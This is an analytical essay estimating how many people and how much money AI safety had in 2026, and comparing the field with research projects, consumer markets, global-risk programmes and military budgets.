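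To get better figures for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson first asked the companies themselves. When they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business information from the web. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her column, reports that Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

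Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's figure. Most of the difference probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition, though the company may also have hired people in the six months between the counts. Glass.ai included people who keep AI tools secure or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted temporary fellows and people who report security flaws for rewards (bug bounties), though few of the latter do a year's work on safety.

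Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that it built safety work into all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. None gave its own figure. The companies know much more than Glass.ai about what their employees do, but they have a reason to describe ordinary product work as safety. Without a breakdown by task, an outsider can't tell whether the estimates are too low, or by how much.

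Replacing McAleese's count of 105 safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with Glass.ai's 373 raises his total from about 1,100 to 1,370. Even if the four companies had 1,000 safety staff, about one in eleven of their employees, the total would be about 2,000. The larger uncertainty is how many people do relevant work in universities and other places that appear on neither list.

### Safety research outside the dedicated field

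Conference papers give some idea of how much AI safety research there is. In 2026 a group of researchers classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety, which covered risks from advanced and misaligned systems; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety.

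| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, because the conferences grew by a factor of about 4.4 and the share of papers on safety grew by a factor of 25. McAleese's count of people grew far less over the same period, mainly because most of the new papers came from outside the organisations he counted.

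The group checked this by searching the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then confirmed each match. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the group could obtain, or about 16%. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers over the whole period, while no other philanthropic funder appeared in more than about ten. The group estimated that its search missed around a tenth of the affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 share to perhaps 17 or 18%.

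Papers counted as safety research in this dataset may have little to do with severe risks. The classifier used titles and abstracts, where academics have some incentive to make their work sound important. The group considered scoring each paper for its relevance to existential risk but found that language models were poor at this and that people sometimes disagreed. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, was the largest category, with 657 papers. Another 1,041 were about training models to behave as intended, making them robust to hostile inputs, or testing them by attacking them (red-teaming). Work in all these areas also helps companies sell reliable products. Only nine papers were about AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is untrustworthy, and three were about biological risks.

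Classification errors could also inflate the total, because safety papers are still a small minority. If the classifier wrongly put 2% of the roughly 11,000 other papers from 2026 under safety, they would make up 220 of the 999 papers counted as safety. But the dataset omits workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The dedicated organisations publish a lot in these places, so they probably produce more than 16% of all safety research.

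### How much the outside work is worth

Several years before this dataset existed, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that academics were contributing far more to AI safety than the usual headcounts suggested. The writer estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and multiplied this by the share of their research that might help with much more powerful systems:

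relevant share = C × CS × SL + S × SL

C is the share of AI research meant to make systems more capable, and S is the share meant to make present systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps make present systems safe. SL is the fraction of safety research on present systems that will still be useful for much more powerful AI.

If there are 90,000 academics, C is 90%, and S, CS and SL are all 10%, then the relevant share is 1.9%, or 1,710 full-time people. The writer assumed that work on neighbouring topics was 80% less effective than direct work on the problem, which leaves the equivalent of about 340 dedicated researchers. At the time, the writer knew of only 37 people working full-time on safety among those posting on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. But if SL is 1% instead of 10%, the academics are equivalent to only 34 dedicated researchers.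 The argument depends heavily on how much of today's safety research will carry over, which nobody has measured.

Commercial pressure should produce some useful alignment methods, even if nobody at the company involved thinks about catastrophic risks. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gave the example of a company building a house-cleaning robot. If engineers train the robot only to minimise dust, it may throw away a dusty heirloom or rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside. The company can't sell the robot until someone finds a way to teach it what the owner wants, which is a simple alignment problem.

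Critics of the estimate thought the 80% discount was much too small. One argued that alignment probably needs people who concentrate on it, and guessed that the dedicated field was doing about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Another said that not knowing about the larger risk might make a researcher's work 10% less useful, or 98% less. A reader with experience in explainable AI thought that more than 90% of research in that area did little to reveal how models work, because much of it aimed to make users trust a system.

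The writer later concluded that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound, which seems fair. The estimate came with a prediction that academic safety research would eventually become much larger than the dedicated field, and by number of conference papers it already has. The critics may still be right about the value of that research, because paper counts don't show which papers made future systems safer. Researchers can help reduce catastrophic risks without intending to, but those without that aim are less likely to choose the problems that matter most for it.

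Other fields also benefit from indirect work. One reply pointed out that nobody says animal welfare gets plenty of attention because many academics study animals. Counting indirect work doesn't change how fields rank if it adds to each in the same proportion, but it matters for a comparison when one field gets much more of it than the other.

### Counting money when someone spends it

When the field consisted of a few organisations, people could measure its spending by adding up their budgets. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* did this for organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It estimates that they spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and the forecast for 2017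 was $10.5 million.

These figures count money when researchers spend it, not when donors announce it. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awarded research grants in 2015. The estimate assumes that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Counting money at this stage helps avoid counting a dollar twice, once when a donor gives it to a grantmaker and again when the grantmaker passes it on.

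Even careful spending totals can be a poor measure of how much work is being done. The same estimate used an assumed cost of $300,000 a year for each company researcher, including overheads and computing. If a poorly funded researcher left a non-profit for OpenAI, her measured cost could rise about tenfold while her work stayed much the same. Several leading researchers moved from non-profits to companies in 2016, so spending probably grew faster than output.

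Funders' totals are a poor substitute for this kind of count today. Coefficient Giving, long the field's best-known philanthropic funder, also supports many other causes. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. That is roughly $650 million a year, shared among global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism movement. It also plans to give more outside AI. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly recommends global health charities, to $1 billion.

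The sums recently pledged are far larger. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what the company, its staff and its founders have pledged.

| Money | Approximate size | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion in shares | Anthropic owns the fund and has announced no timetable for grants |
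| Employees' pledges | $23 billion in shares | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for employees' pledges | $53 billion in shares | An estimate of what the pledges would attract |
| Founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity | $112 billion in shares | Voluntary and revocable, with recipients undecided |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | Given during 2026 |

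The first four rows use different share prices, from $83 to $95, and the totals change with the market. Within days of the sale, a fall in the share price cut the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match from $156 billion to $144 billion. Donated money can also go unspent for years. Many employees may put their shares in donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but don't have to pay out a set amount each year.

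Canelakes does not report that any part of these pledges is reserved for AI safety. Anthropic has made some firmer commitments, but most are for other purposes, including $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. Only the last item in the table, $40 million for Public First Action, is money already given for work that clearly belongs in the broad count. The group campaigns for safeguards on AI, and the sum is large by the standards of the field.

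The pledges could still change the field's finances quickly. If the people who made them gave away 5% of the $144 billion each year, and only 5% of those gifts went to AI safety, the field would gain $360 million a year. But both percentages are guesses, and the money should count only as a forecast until someone spends it.

### Three counts

The available evidence supports three counts, each with a different boundary. They are rough enough that only the first digit means much.

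The low count is McAleese's narrow count, which was 1,100 FTEs in September 2025. It includes people at organisations that identify themselves with AI safety and in dedicated teams at companies and governments. It is probably already too low for late 2026, but anyone can check the list.

The middle count is a cautious version of the broad count for 2026. It replaces McAleese's company figures with Glass.ai's 373, and adds 500 FTEs for fellows as well as researchers who publish safety papers without any connection to a tracked safety organisation. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. If NeurIPS accepts half as many, the total will be about 1,500, of which about 1,250 will have no such connection. Assuming each paper takes one year of full-time work in total across its contributors, these papers add 1,250 FTEs and bring the middle count to about 3,000. If each paper takes two years,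 the count would be closer to 4,500.

This is close to 80,000 Hours' figure of a few thousand. But 80,000 Hours reached that figure by judging that McAleese had missed many people at organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety, rather than by compiling a separate list, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

The high count uses the broadest definition, which includes all academic research that the conference classifier would label as safety. Applying the 8.3% share from 2026 to the older estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academics gives 7,000 to 8,500 people, with a midpoint of about 7,750. This assumes that the conferences are typical of academic AI research. The figure is too high in that academics spend much of their time teaching, but there are probably more of them now than when the estimate was made. The high count also assumes that the companies' complaint about Glass.ai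 is right, and includes 1,000 safety staff at those companies. The total is about 10,000 people.

No funder's accounts match these boundaries, so the simplest way to estimate spending is to multiply the number of people by what each costs. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a budget of $1.75 million and seven research fellows, or $250,000 per fellow. The table uses that figure for everyone outside the companies. For company staff, the low count uses the older figure of $300,000, and the other two counts use $1 million because MacAskill reports starting pay of about that much at some employers. Under this method, a grant from Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation or a newly rich Anthropic employee counts only when it pays for someone's work.

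| Where people work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed non-profits, start-ups and university groups, plus fellows in the middle and high counts | 850 people, $210 million | 1,350 people, $340 million | 1,350 people, $340 million |
| Government bodies | 135 people, $30 million | 135 people, $30 million | 135 people, $30 million |
| AI companies | 110 people, $30 million | 370 people, $370 million | 1,000 people, $1 billion |
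| Other researchers, mainly in universities | Not counted | 1,250 people, $310 million | 7,750 people, $1.9 billion |
| Rounded total | 1,100 people, $300 million a year | 3,000 people, $1 billion a year | 10,000 people, $3 billion a year |

The money is less certain than the headcounts. If the field spent $200 million to $300 million in 2022, as participants in the 2023 forum discussion guessed, McAleese's 400 FTEs cost $500,000 to $750,000 each, two to three times the rate used here. The participants may have included large purchases of computing power and other non-staff costs, or McAleese may have missed some people. At the rate their guess implies, the low count would cost about $550 million to $825 million a year. The table also leaves out spending that employs few people, such as political advertising. Its government row covers only specialist bodies, and the university research that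 governments fund is counted under universities.

In the high count, a professor whose robustness paper might one day help with alignment counts as much as someone who works on alignment all year. If the outside academics' work is 80% less effective, the 10,000 people are equivalent to about 4,000 dedicated ones, and if it is 98% less effective, to about 2,600. Most of the difference between the middle and high counts therefore depends on how useful the outside research is, which surveying more organisations would not settle. Better figures from the companies would improve the spending estimate more than the headcount. Another 500 safety staff at $1 million each would raise the middle estimate of spending by half, but the number of people by only a sixth.

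## Choosing what to compare the field with

Whether a count such as 3,000 people is large or small depends on what one compares it with. In Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, the essayist Scott Alexander describes Leading the Future, a political fund that the AI industry started in 2025 with $200 million. He expects it to attack candidates who want to regulate AI. The fund has about 2% as much money as the American almond industry, but more than twice the $87 million raised in 2024 by AIPAC, a pro-Israel group that Alexander considers far more effective than any other political organisation. AIPAC is the relevant comparison for judging whether the fund can swing an election, because both spend their money on elections and the almond industry's revenue is unrelated to them.

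### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability face a version of this difficulty. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. The death rate might be 6% among all women her age, 15% among smokers and 2% among marathon runners. She belongs to all three groups, and too few marathon runners smoke to give a reliable rate for people who do both.

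This is the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek explains that one can classify the same event in various ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. He argues that the rival interpretations of probability have their own versions of the problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Many people had thought it was a problem only for those who define probabilities as frequencies.

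AI safety also belongs to many classes. It is a research field, a response to a global risk, a cost of making a product and a cause that donors support. The members of each class vary widely in size. An insurer can check her forecasts against later deaths, but nobody can observe the right number of AI safety workers, so there is no record of which class leads to good judgments about the field's size.

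The best way to choose among the classes is to ask why the other workforce is as big as it is. Renewable energy employs millions of people because somebody has to install each turbine and solar panel. If nothing similar determines how many people AI safety needs, the ratio between the two workforces is not evidence that AI safety is neglected.

### Tests for a fair comparison

A comparison is fair to the extent that it passes six tests.

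1. Same unit. People belong beside people, and a year's spending beside a year's spending. A list of everyone who contributed to a project over 13 years is not a headcount.
2. Same territory and year. A worldwide field needs a worldwide comparator. The date matters too, because McAleese's counts of AI safety workers nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025.
3. Same boundary. If the other total includes contractors, support staff and part-time academics, the AI safety total should include them as well.
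4. Similar function. A person who installs heat pumps and a person who looks for ways to supervise AI models each count as one worker, but they do quite different things for their fields.
5. Similar stage. A few thousand people can develop a vaccine, but giving it to everyone takes far more. A field that is still searching for a solution may need fewer people than one that is putting a known solution into practice.
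6. Some reason to think the comparator is about the right size. AI safety could match a badly underfunded field and still be underfunded itself.

Better data can correct mistakes about units, dates and boundaries. Differences in function and stage are harder to correct for, and the final test is the hardest to pass. A comparison that fails it shows only that one field is smaller than another, even if the two are perfectly matched in every other way.

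### Beetles, ice cream and almonds

The best-known comparisons measure the effort to prevent catastrophe against something trivial. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, about risks that threaten the entire future of humanity. One of his charts shows how many academic papers the Scopus database listed in August 2012 on dung beetles, *Star Trek*, the compound zinc oxalate, and human extinction. *Endgame Philosophy* gives totals of 900 for dung beetles and fewer than 50 for human extinction.

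The result depends heavily on the search terms. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019) repeated the exercise on Google Scholar, using results since 2018. Dung beetles got 1,830 results and "human extinction" got 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" brought the second total to 940, and adding terms for asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts brought it to 1,180. When the author left out bare citations, the dung beetle total fell to 1,080 and human extinction had more results. But that lead was false, because a sample showed that many of the human extinction results had nothing to do with threats to humanity, while the beetle papers were about beetles.

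Even a perfect count of papers would miss most of the effort to prevent human extinction. According to the same post, governments and others outside academia probably spend much more on that than on dung beetles. The post adds that beetles are far easier to study. A student can take bug traps to a nearby national park, whereas few courses cover human extinction and few methods reliably lead to progress. Bostrom gave similar reasons for the shortage of papers. The subject crosses several disciplines, and the biggest risks don't suit standard research methods. He also warned that new money might go mainly to minor risks that are convenient to study within established disciplines.

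For that reason, matching dung beetle research in number of papers would not prove much. In 2026 two machine-learning conferences accepted 999 papers that a classifier labelled as AI safety, more than the number of dung beetle papers Scopus lists for 2012. Few people would conclude from this that AI safety now has enough researchers.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, uses ice cream as his comparison. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reports his estimate that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a seminar where he made the same comparison. The ice cream market was worth about $60 billion in 2018, so AI safety spending of $1 billion a year is about a sixtieth of it. Ord's claim, however, covers all existential risks. Climate change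 is one of the human-made dangers he discusses, and the world spends much more than $60 billion a year on it, so his claim holds only if most of that money doesn't count as preventing existential risk.

In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord also says that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, had just four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. The figures were $1.4 million a year for the office that supports the treaty and $2.8 million for the restaurant. The office is still very small. The Biological Weapons Convention's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five of its officers and an intern, who ran the meeting.

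But 119 countries sent delegations to that meeting, and most of the people who try to prevent biological attacks work for national governments, so the office's budget is a poor measure of the world's effort. The delegations also could not agree on a programme of work or on rules of procedure, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

Alexander's almond comparison comes from an earlier essay, Slate Star Codex's *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds* (2019). Candidates, parties and outside groups spent about $5 billion on the 2018 American elections, while the almond industry earned $12 billion a year. Alexander added $3.5 billion for lobbying, about $500 million for think tanks, and the budgets of the big advocacy groups, and the total was still $2 billion less than the almond industry's revenue. The comparison doesn't quite pass the territory test, because he treats that revenue as American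 spending on almonds, although American growers export most of their crop.

His explanation of the gap matters more than its exact size. Someone who spends $2 on almonds gets $2 worth of almonds, but $2 given to a candidate achieves nothing unless millions of others give too. Most people therefore keep their money, however much they care about the result. Bostrom makes the same argument about existential risk. Safety is a global public good, so everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid. A country that pays for it captures only a small part of the benefit, and future generations, who would gain the most, cannot pay. This is a good reason to expect civilisational neglect, and it does not depend on the comparison with almonds.

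But spending may be small for other reasons. Alexander considers the view of the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues that donations buy little influence, in which case it would be sensible for companies to give so little. Alexander also says he doesn't want more money in politics. Rival campaigns largely cancel each other out, so society could be spending too much on elections even though it spends more on almonds.

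Comparisons with consumer goods are a useful reply to anyone who says society can't afford more safety research. The ice cream market is worth $60 billion, so a 2% tax on it would raise $1.2 billion, more than the $1 billion that AI safety receives. But these comparisons are no basis for a target for the field, because the size of the ice cream market depends on population, prices and appetite, not on how many researchers AI safety needs.

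### Spending on building AI

Investment in AI is more closely connected to the risk, because it pays for the systems that might be dangerous. Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up four American companies' capital spending, which is their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. In October 2026, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion during the year, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, for a total of about $730 billion. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before.

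AI safety's $1 billion is about a seven-hundredth of that total. At their third-quarter rate, the four companies spend $1 billion every ten and a half hours. Their total is about 240 times the high estimate for safety, $3 billion, and about 2,400 times the low estimate, $300 million.

These ratios partly reflect the price of hardware. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that most, but not all, of the money is going to AI, and that Meta attributed part of an earlier increase in its forecast to higher component prices. When memory chips become more expensive, the same data centre costs more and AI safety looks more neglected, even if companies build no more models and employ just as many researchers. In October Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in providing capacity, which raised safety's share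 of the total very slightly.

The investment may also be the wrong size. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis which found that the same four companies and Oracle made $556.9 billion of capital investments in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. This had not happened since 2011, and investors were starting to doubt that the money would pay off quickly enough. Morgan Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after such investment, went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion within a year. If the companies lost confidence and halved their spending, safety's share would double without any new safety work.

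The more basic difficulty is that safety work need not grow in step with capital costs. Once researchers discover a better way of training models to be honest, developers can use it in every model they train, and the discovery costs no more if they build twice as many data centres. Other safety work does grow with use. If a second AI system checks every action the first one takes, the cost rises with the number of actions. If such monitoring added 1% to the companies' capital spending, it would cost about $7.3 billion a year, more than twice the highest estimate of the whole field's spending, but would require hardly any new researchers.

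So nobody can work out the right ratio of safety spending to capital spending from capital spending alone. They would also need to know how much of the necessary work is research and how much is routine checking. The actual ratio is better evidence of what the industry could afford and what it chooses to buy.

Comparing staff with staff avoids the problem of chip prices. Glass.ai estimates that about 3% of staff at four AI companies work full-time on safety, though the companies dispute its count. That share is over 20 times as large as safety's share in the comparison with capital spending. The staff comparison still doesn't show what the share should be, but it passes the tests of unit and boundary, and an outsider could repeat it each year to see whether safety teams are growing as fast as the rest of the staff.

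### Large research projects

Readers of McAleese's 2025 count of 1,100 people in AI safety disagreed about what to compare it with. One suggested climate change. Britain had 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in 2023, according to official statistics, and there were 16.2 million jobs in renewable energy worldwide. The reader thought this hinted at how "puny" the AI safety numbers were, but someone else objected that these are not research jobs.

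McAleese replied that the choice of comparison could support almost any verdict. He put the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 people, at one extreme and Isaac Newton, who worked out the law of gravitation alone, at the other. He considered some projects more like AI safety because they were recent, technical and focused on a specific challenge. These included the Human Genome Project, the ITER fusion reactor in France, the particle physics laboratory CERN, and the Covid-19 vaccine that Pfizer and BioNTech developed. By his figures, each had about 2,000 to 3,000 researchers, and he concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem.

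His figures came from ChatGPT with web search. The organisations' own figures are similar in size, but they don't all measure the same thing.

- CERN employs about 2,600 staff. Most of them are engineers, technicians and administrators, and some 12,000 visiting scientists do most of the research.
- The ITER Organization directly employs about 1,000 people. ChatGPT's figure of 5,000 seems to include contractors and the partner countries' own agencies.
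- More than 2,800 researchers shared the authorship of the 2004 paper on the finished human genome. They include everyone who took part over many years, so far fewer were at work at any one time. The American government spent about $2.7 billion on the project in 1991 dollars. At today's prices that is roughly $500 million a year for 13 years.

The comparison with CERN, the physics laboratory, depends heavily on who is counted. CERN's 2,600 staff are comparable with the low count of 1,100 AI safety workers, since both figures leave out researchers employed elsewhere. By this measure, AI safety is about two fifths of CERN's size. Adding visiting scientists brings CERN's total close to 15,000, which is comparable with the high count of 10,000 for AI safety, since that includes academics who spend only part of their time on relevant work. AI safety is then about two thirds of CERN's size, which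 roughly agrees with the first result. Mismatched counts could make AI safety look anywhere from a fourteenth of CERN's size (1,100 against 15,000) to nearly four times as large (10,000 against 2,600).

All of McAleese's examples are closer to AI safety in function than green jobs are, because they are mostly research and engineering. It is less clear that they are at a similar stage. By the time the Human Genome Project was sequencing on a large scale, its scientists knew how to read DNA and roughly how many letters they had to read. CERN's engineers built the Large Hadron Collider to a detailed design. AI safety researchers don't agree on what a solution would look like, so they can't divide the remaining work in the same way. The vaccine's developers also relied on decades of earlier research on messenger RNA, which a count of the 2020 team leaves out.

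The list is also mostly successes. People asked to name famous research projects tend to remember the ones that worked, but a fair sample would include efforts of the same size that failed. ITER's success is still uncertain, because it has yet to run a fusion experiment and is not expected to begin research operations until the 2030s. The examples show that a few thousand people can solve some hard problems, but they provide little evidence about how likely a few thousand people are to solve this one.

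A reader replied to McAleese that even if a few thousand people might be enough, having too few would be much worse than having too many. That is a reasonable argument for a larger field, but it depends on the stakes and on what extra people would cost, not on CERN's staff numbers. About half of McAleese's 1,100 people work on governance, and a physics laboratory is not a good guide to how many people that takes.

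### Other global risks

Efforts to prevent climate change, pandemics and nuclear terrorism are closer in purpose to AI safety. People cannot protect themselves from these threats alone, and governments do most of the organised work to prevent them.

The totals for climate change are large because the world is already putting known solutions into practice. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group that tracks climate spending, estimated that the world invested about $1.9 trillion in reducing and adapting to climate change in 2023. Much of this paid for solar farms, electric cars and railways, some of which people would want even if the climate were stable. The British definition of green jobs also goes beyond climate change to include work that protects or restores the environment in general.

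Scientific reviews commissioned by governments allow a comparison of similar work. The main volumes of the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published in 2021 and 2022, had more than 700 authors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had more than 100 expert contributors. That suggests a gap of about seven to one, compared with 5,400 to one between renewable energy jobs and the middle count of AI safety workers. The comparison is still rough, because the IPCC assessment took several years and is much longer, and climate science is a far older discipline.

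Comparing AI safety with pandemic work gives two quite different answers, depending on which work is counted. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world needed about $31 billion a year to prepare for and respond to pandemics, including $10.5 billion of new international money. AI safety's $1 billion is about 3% of the $31 billion. The estimate is unusually useful for comparison because it is a judgement about what the world should spend, although the organisations that made it would help to spend the money. But most of the money would go on ongoing costs such as laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers, and much less on the narrower work on catastrophic biological risks. If the world spends $1 billion a year on that narrower work, as Linch assumed in the 2023 forum discussion, AI safety already receives about the same amount.

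The United States alone spent about $2.6 billion in 2024 on its programme to stop nuclear weapons and materials from spreading. Worldwide spending on AI safety is about two fifths of that. The programme's staff and contractors secure and remove dangerous materials, and install equipment to detect smuggling. They often know what they are looking for and what a secure site requires. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is protecting a model's files from theft, which is only a small part of the field.

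These comparisons are much better than the one with ice cream on function, but weaker on the final test. People buy ice cream for themselves, so there is some reason to think the world buys about as much as it wants. Protection against a global risk is a public good, and on Bostrom's argument the world will tend to buy too little of it. If every global risk receives too little money, AI safety could receive as much as pandemic prevention and both could still be neglected. So if AI safety receives much less than other global risks, that is stronger evidence of neglect than equal funding would be evidence against it. The gap may still exist only because the other risks cost more to deal with.

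### Reporting the range

The table compares AI safety with each kind of organization, using the middle estimates for the field, 3,000 people and $1 billion a year. The ranges in brackets use the low and high estimates.

| Comparator | Its size | AI safety relative to it | Impression | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy jobs worldwide, 2023 | 16.2 million people | 0.02% (0.007% to 0.06%) | Tiny | Mostly building and running equipment |
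| Capital spending by four companies, 2026 | $730 billion | 0.14% (0.04% to 0.4%) | Tiny | Depends on hardware prices |
| Ice cream, 2018 | $60 billion | 1.7% (0.5% to 5%) | Tiny | Nothing in common with safety work |
| Estimated need for pandemic preparedness | $31 billion a year | 3% (1% to 10%) | Small | A proposed total, mostly for running services |
| US nuclear non-proliferation, 2024 | $2.6 billion | 40% (10% to 115%) | Ordinary | One country against the whole world |
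| CERN's own staff | 2,600 people | 115% (40% to 385%) | Ordinary | Leaves out visiting scientists |
| American spending on the Human Genome Project | $500 million a year | 2 times (0.6 to 6 times) | Fairly large | A single task with a known end |
| ITER Organization's own staff | 1,000 people | 3 times (1.1 to 10 times) | Large | Leaves out contractors and partner agencies |
| Biological Weapons Convention support office | 5 officers | 600 times (220 to 2,000 times) | Enormous | A secretariat, not the whole effort |

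The AI safety estimates differ by a factor of about ten. The ratios in the table differ by a factor of more than three million, even with only the middle estimates. In a debate about whether AI safety is small, the choice of comparison will usually matter far more than any error in the count.

It is better to discard the comparisons that fail badly, and say why the others remain, than to average the verdicts. The average depends on which comparators happen to be on the list, so adding chocolate and coffee would make AI safety look smaller, and adding three more treaty offices would make it look larger. Which comparisons fail depends on the question. CERN and the Human Genome Project are more useful than the renewable energy industry for judging the size of a research effort. The AI industry's capital spending is very relevant to its ability to pay, while CERN is not.

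A writer can avoid choosing a comparator for its effect by settling on it before working out the ratio, and by also giving the best comparison that suggests the opposite. The writer can also state what is counted on each side. An honest writer would put the field at 1,100 to 10,000 people, depending on how much outside research the count includes. With matched boundaries, the field has between two fifths and two thirds as many people as CERN, and its yearly spending is well under 1% of what four companies are investing mainly in AI. Neither ratio shows how large the field should be.

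## Comparing AI safety with armies and military budgets

The world's governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). That is about 2,900 times the middle estimate of AI safety spending, $1 billion a year. The gap in headcount is much smaller, and very small armies have fewer people than AI safety does. The troop numbers in the table are NATO's estimates for 2025.

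| Comparator, 2025 | Its size | Multiple of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| World military spending | $2,887 billion | 2,900 (960 to 9,600) |
| American military spending | $954 billion | 950 (320 to 3,200) |
| British military spending | $89 billion | 89 (30 to 300) |
| American armed forces | 1,291,300 people | 430 (130 to 1,200) |
| British armed forces | 126,100 people | 42 (13 to 115) |
| Montenegro's armed forces | 1,700 people | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.5) |
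| Luxembourg's armed forces | 1,000 people | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.9) |

The first number in the last column is based on the middle estimates for AI safety (3,000 people and $1 billion), and the numbers in brackets are based on the high and low estimates.

The comparison depends on which country is chosen and whether people or money is counted. The American forces have 430 times as many people as the AI safety field, while the field has three times as many as Luxembourg's army, and Iceland, also a NATO member, has no armed forces. Luxembourg still spends more than the field does. NATO (2025) expected its defence spending that year to be $1.35 billion, about a third more than the whole world spends on AI safety.

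The troop numbers are less precise than they look. NATO counts peacetime strength and leaves out trained reserves. Our World in Data publishes figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which also leave out reservists but include paramilitary forces that could support or replace the regular army. NATO also revises its estimates. In June 2025 it expected Türkiye to have 494,500 military personnel that year, but its later annual report put the number at 370,300. The difference is about 40 times the size of the AI safety field, so a better count of AI safety researchers would do little to improve comparisons with large armies.

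The table also compares a worldwide field with national forces. The gap is wider when each army is compared with its own government's AI safety specialists. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese counted ten full-time equivalents at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or one for every 129,000 members of the American forces, and 75 at Britain's AI Security Institute, or one for every 1,700 British troops. But governments also pay for relevant work elsewhere, including in universities.

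### The Belief-Consistency Letter

Lee makes the fullest argument from military budgets in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military, which is 8,000 times Lee's figure of $0.1 billion for AI safety spending. Lee argues that anyone who accepts this ratio must also believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk.

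To turn that into a probability, Lee assumes that the military risk to a powerful country is no worse than an 8% chance of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten by 2100. Dividing 8% by 8,000 gives 0.001%. Typical forecasts for AI are far higher. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecaster with a strong track record put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 at 2.13%. The median AI expert put it at 12%, and members of the public put it at 5%.

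Lee answers policymakers who think the experts are wrong with a rule of probability: a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold after further study, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. Suppose a policymaker sees a 0.05% chance that further study would bring her round to the experts' estimate of 2%. Her present estimate must then be at least 0.05% of 2%, which is 0.001%. For her estimate to be lower, she must be more than 99.95% sure that she would never come to agree with the experts.

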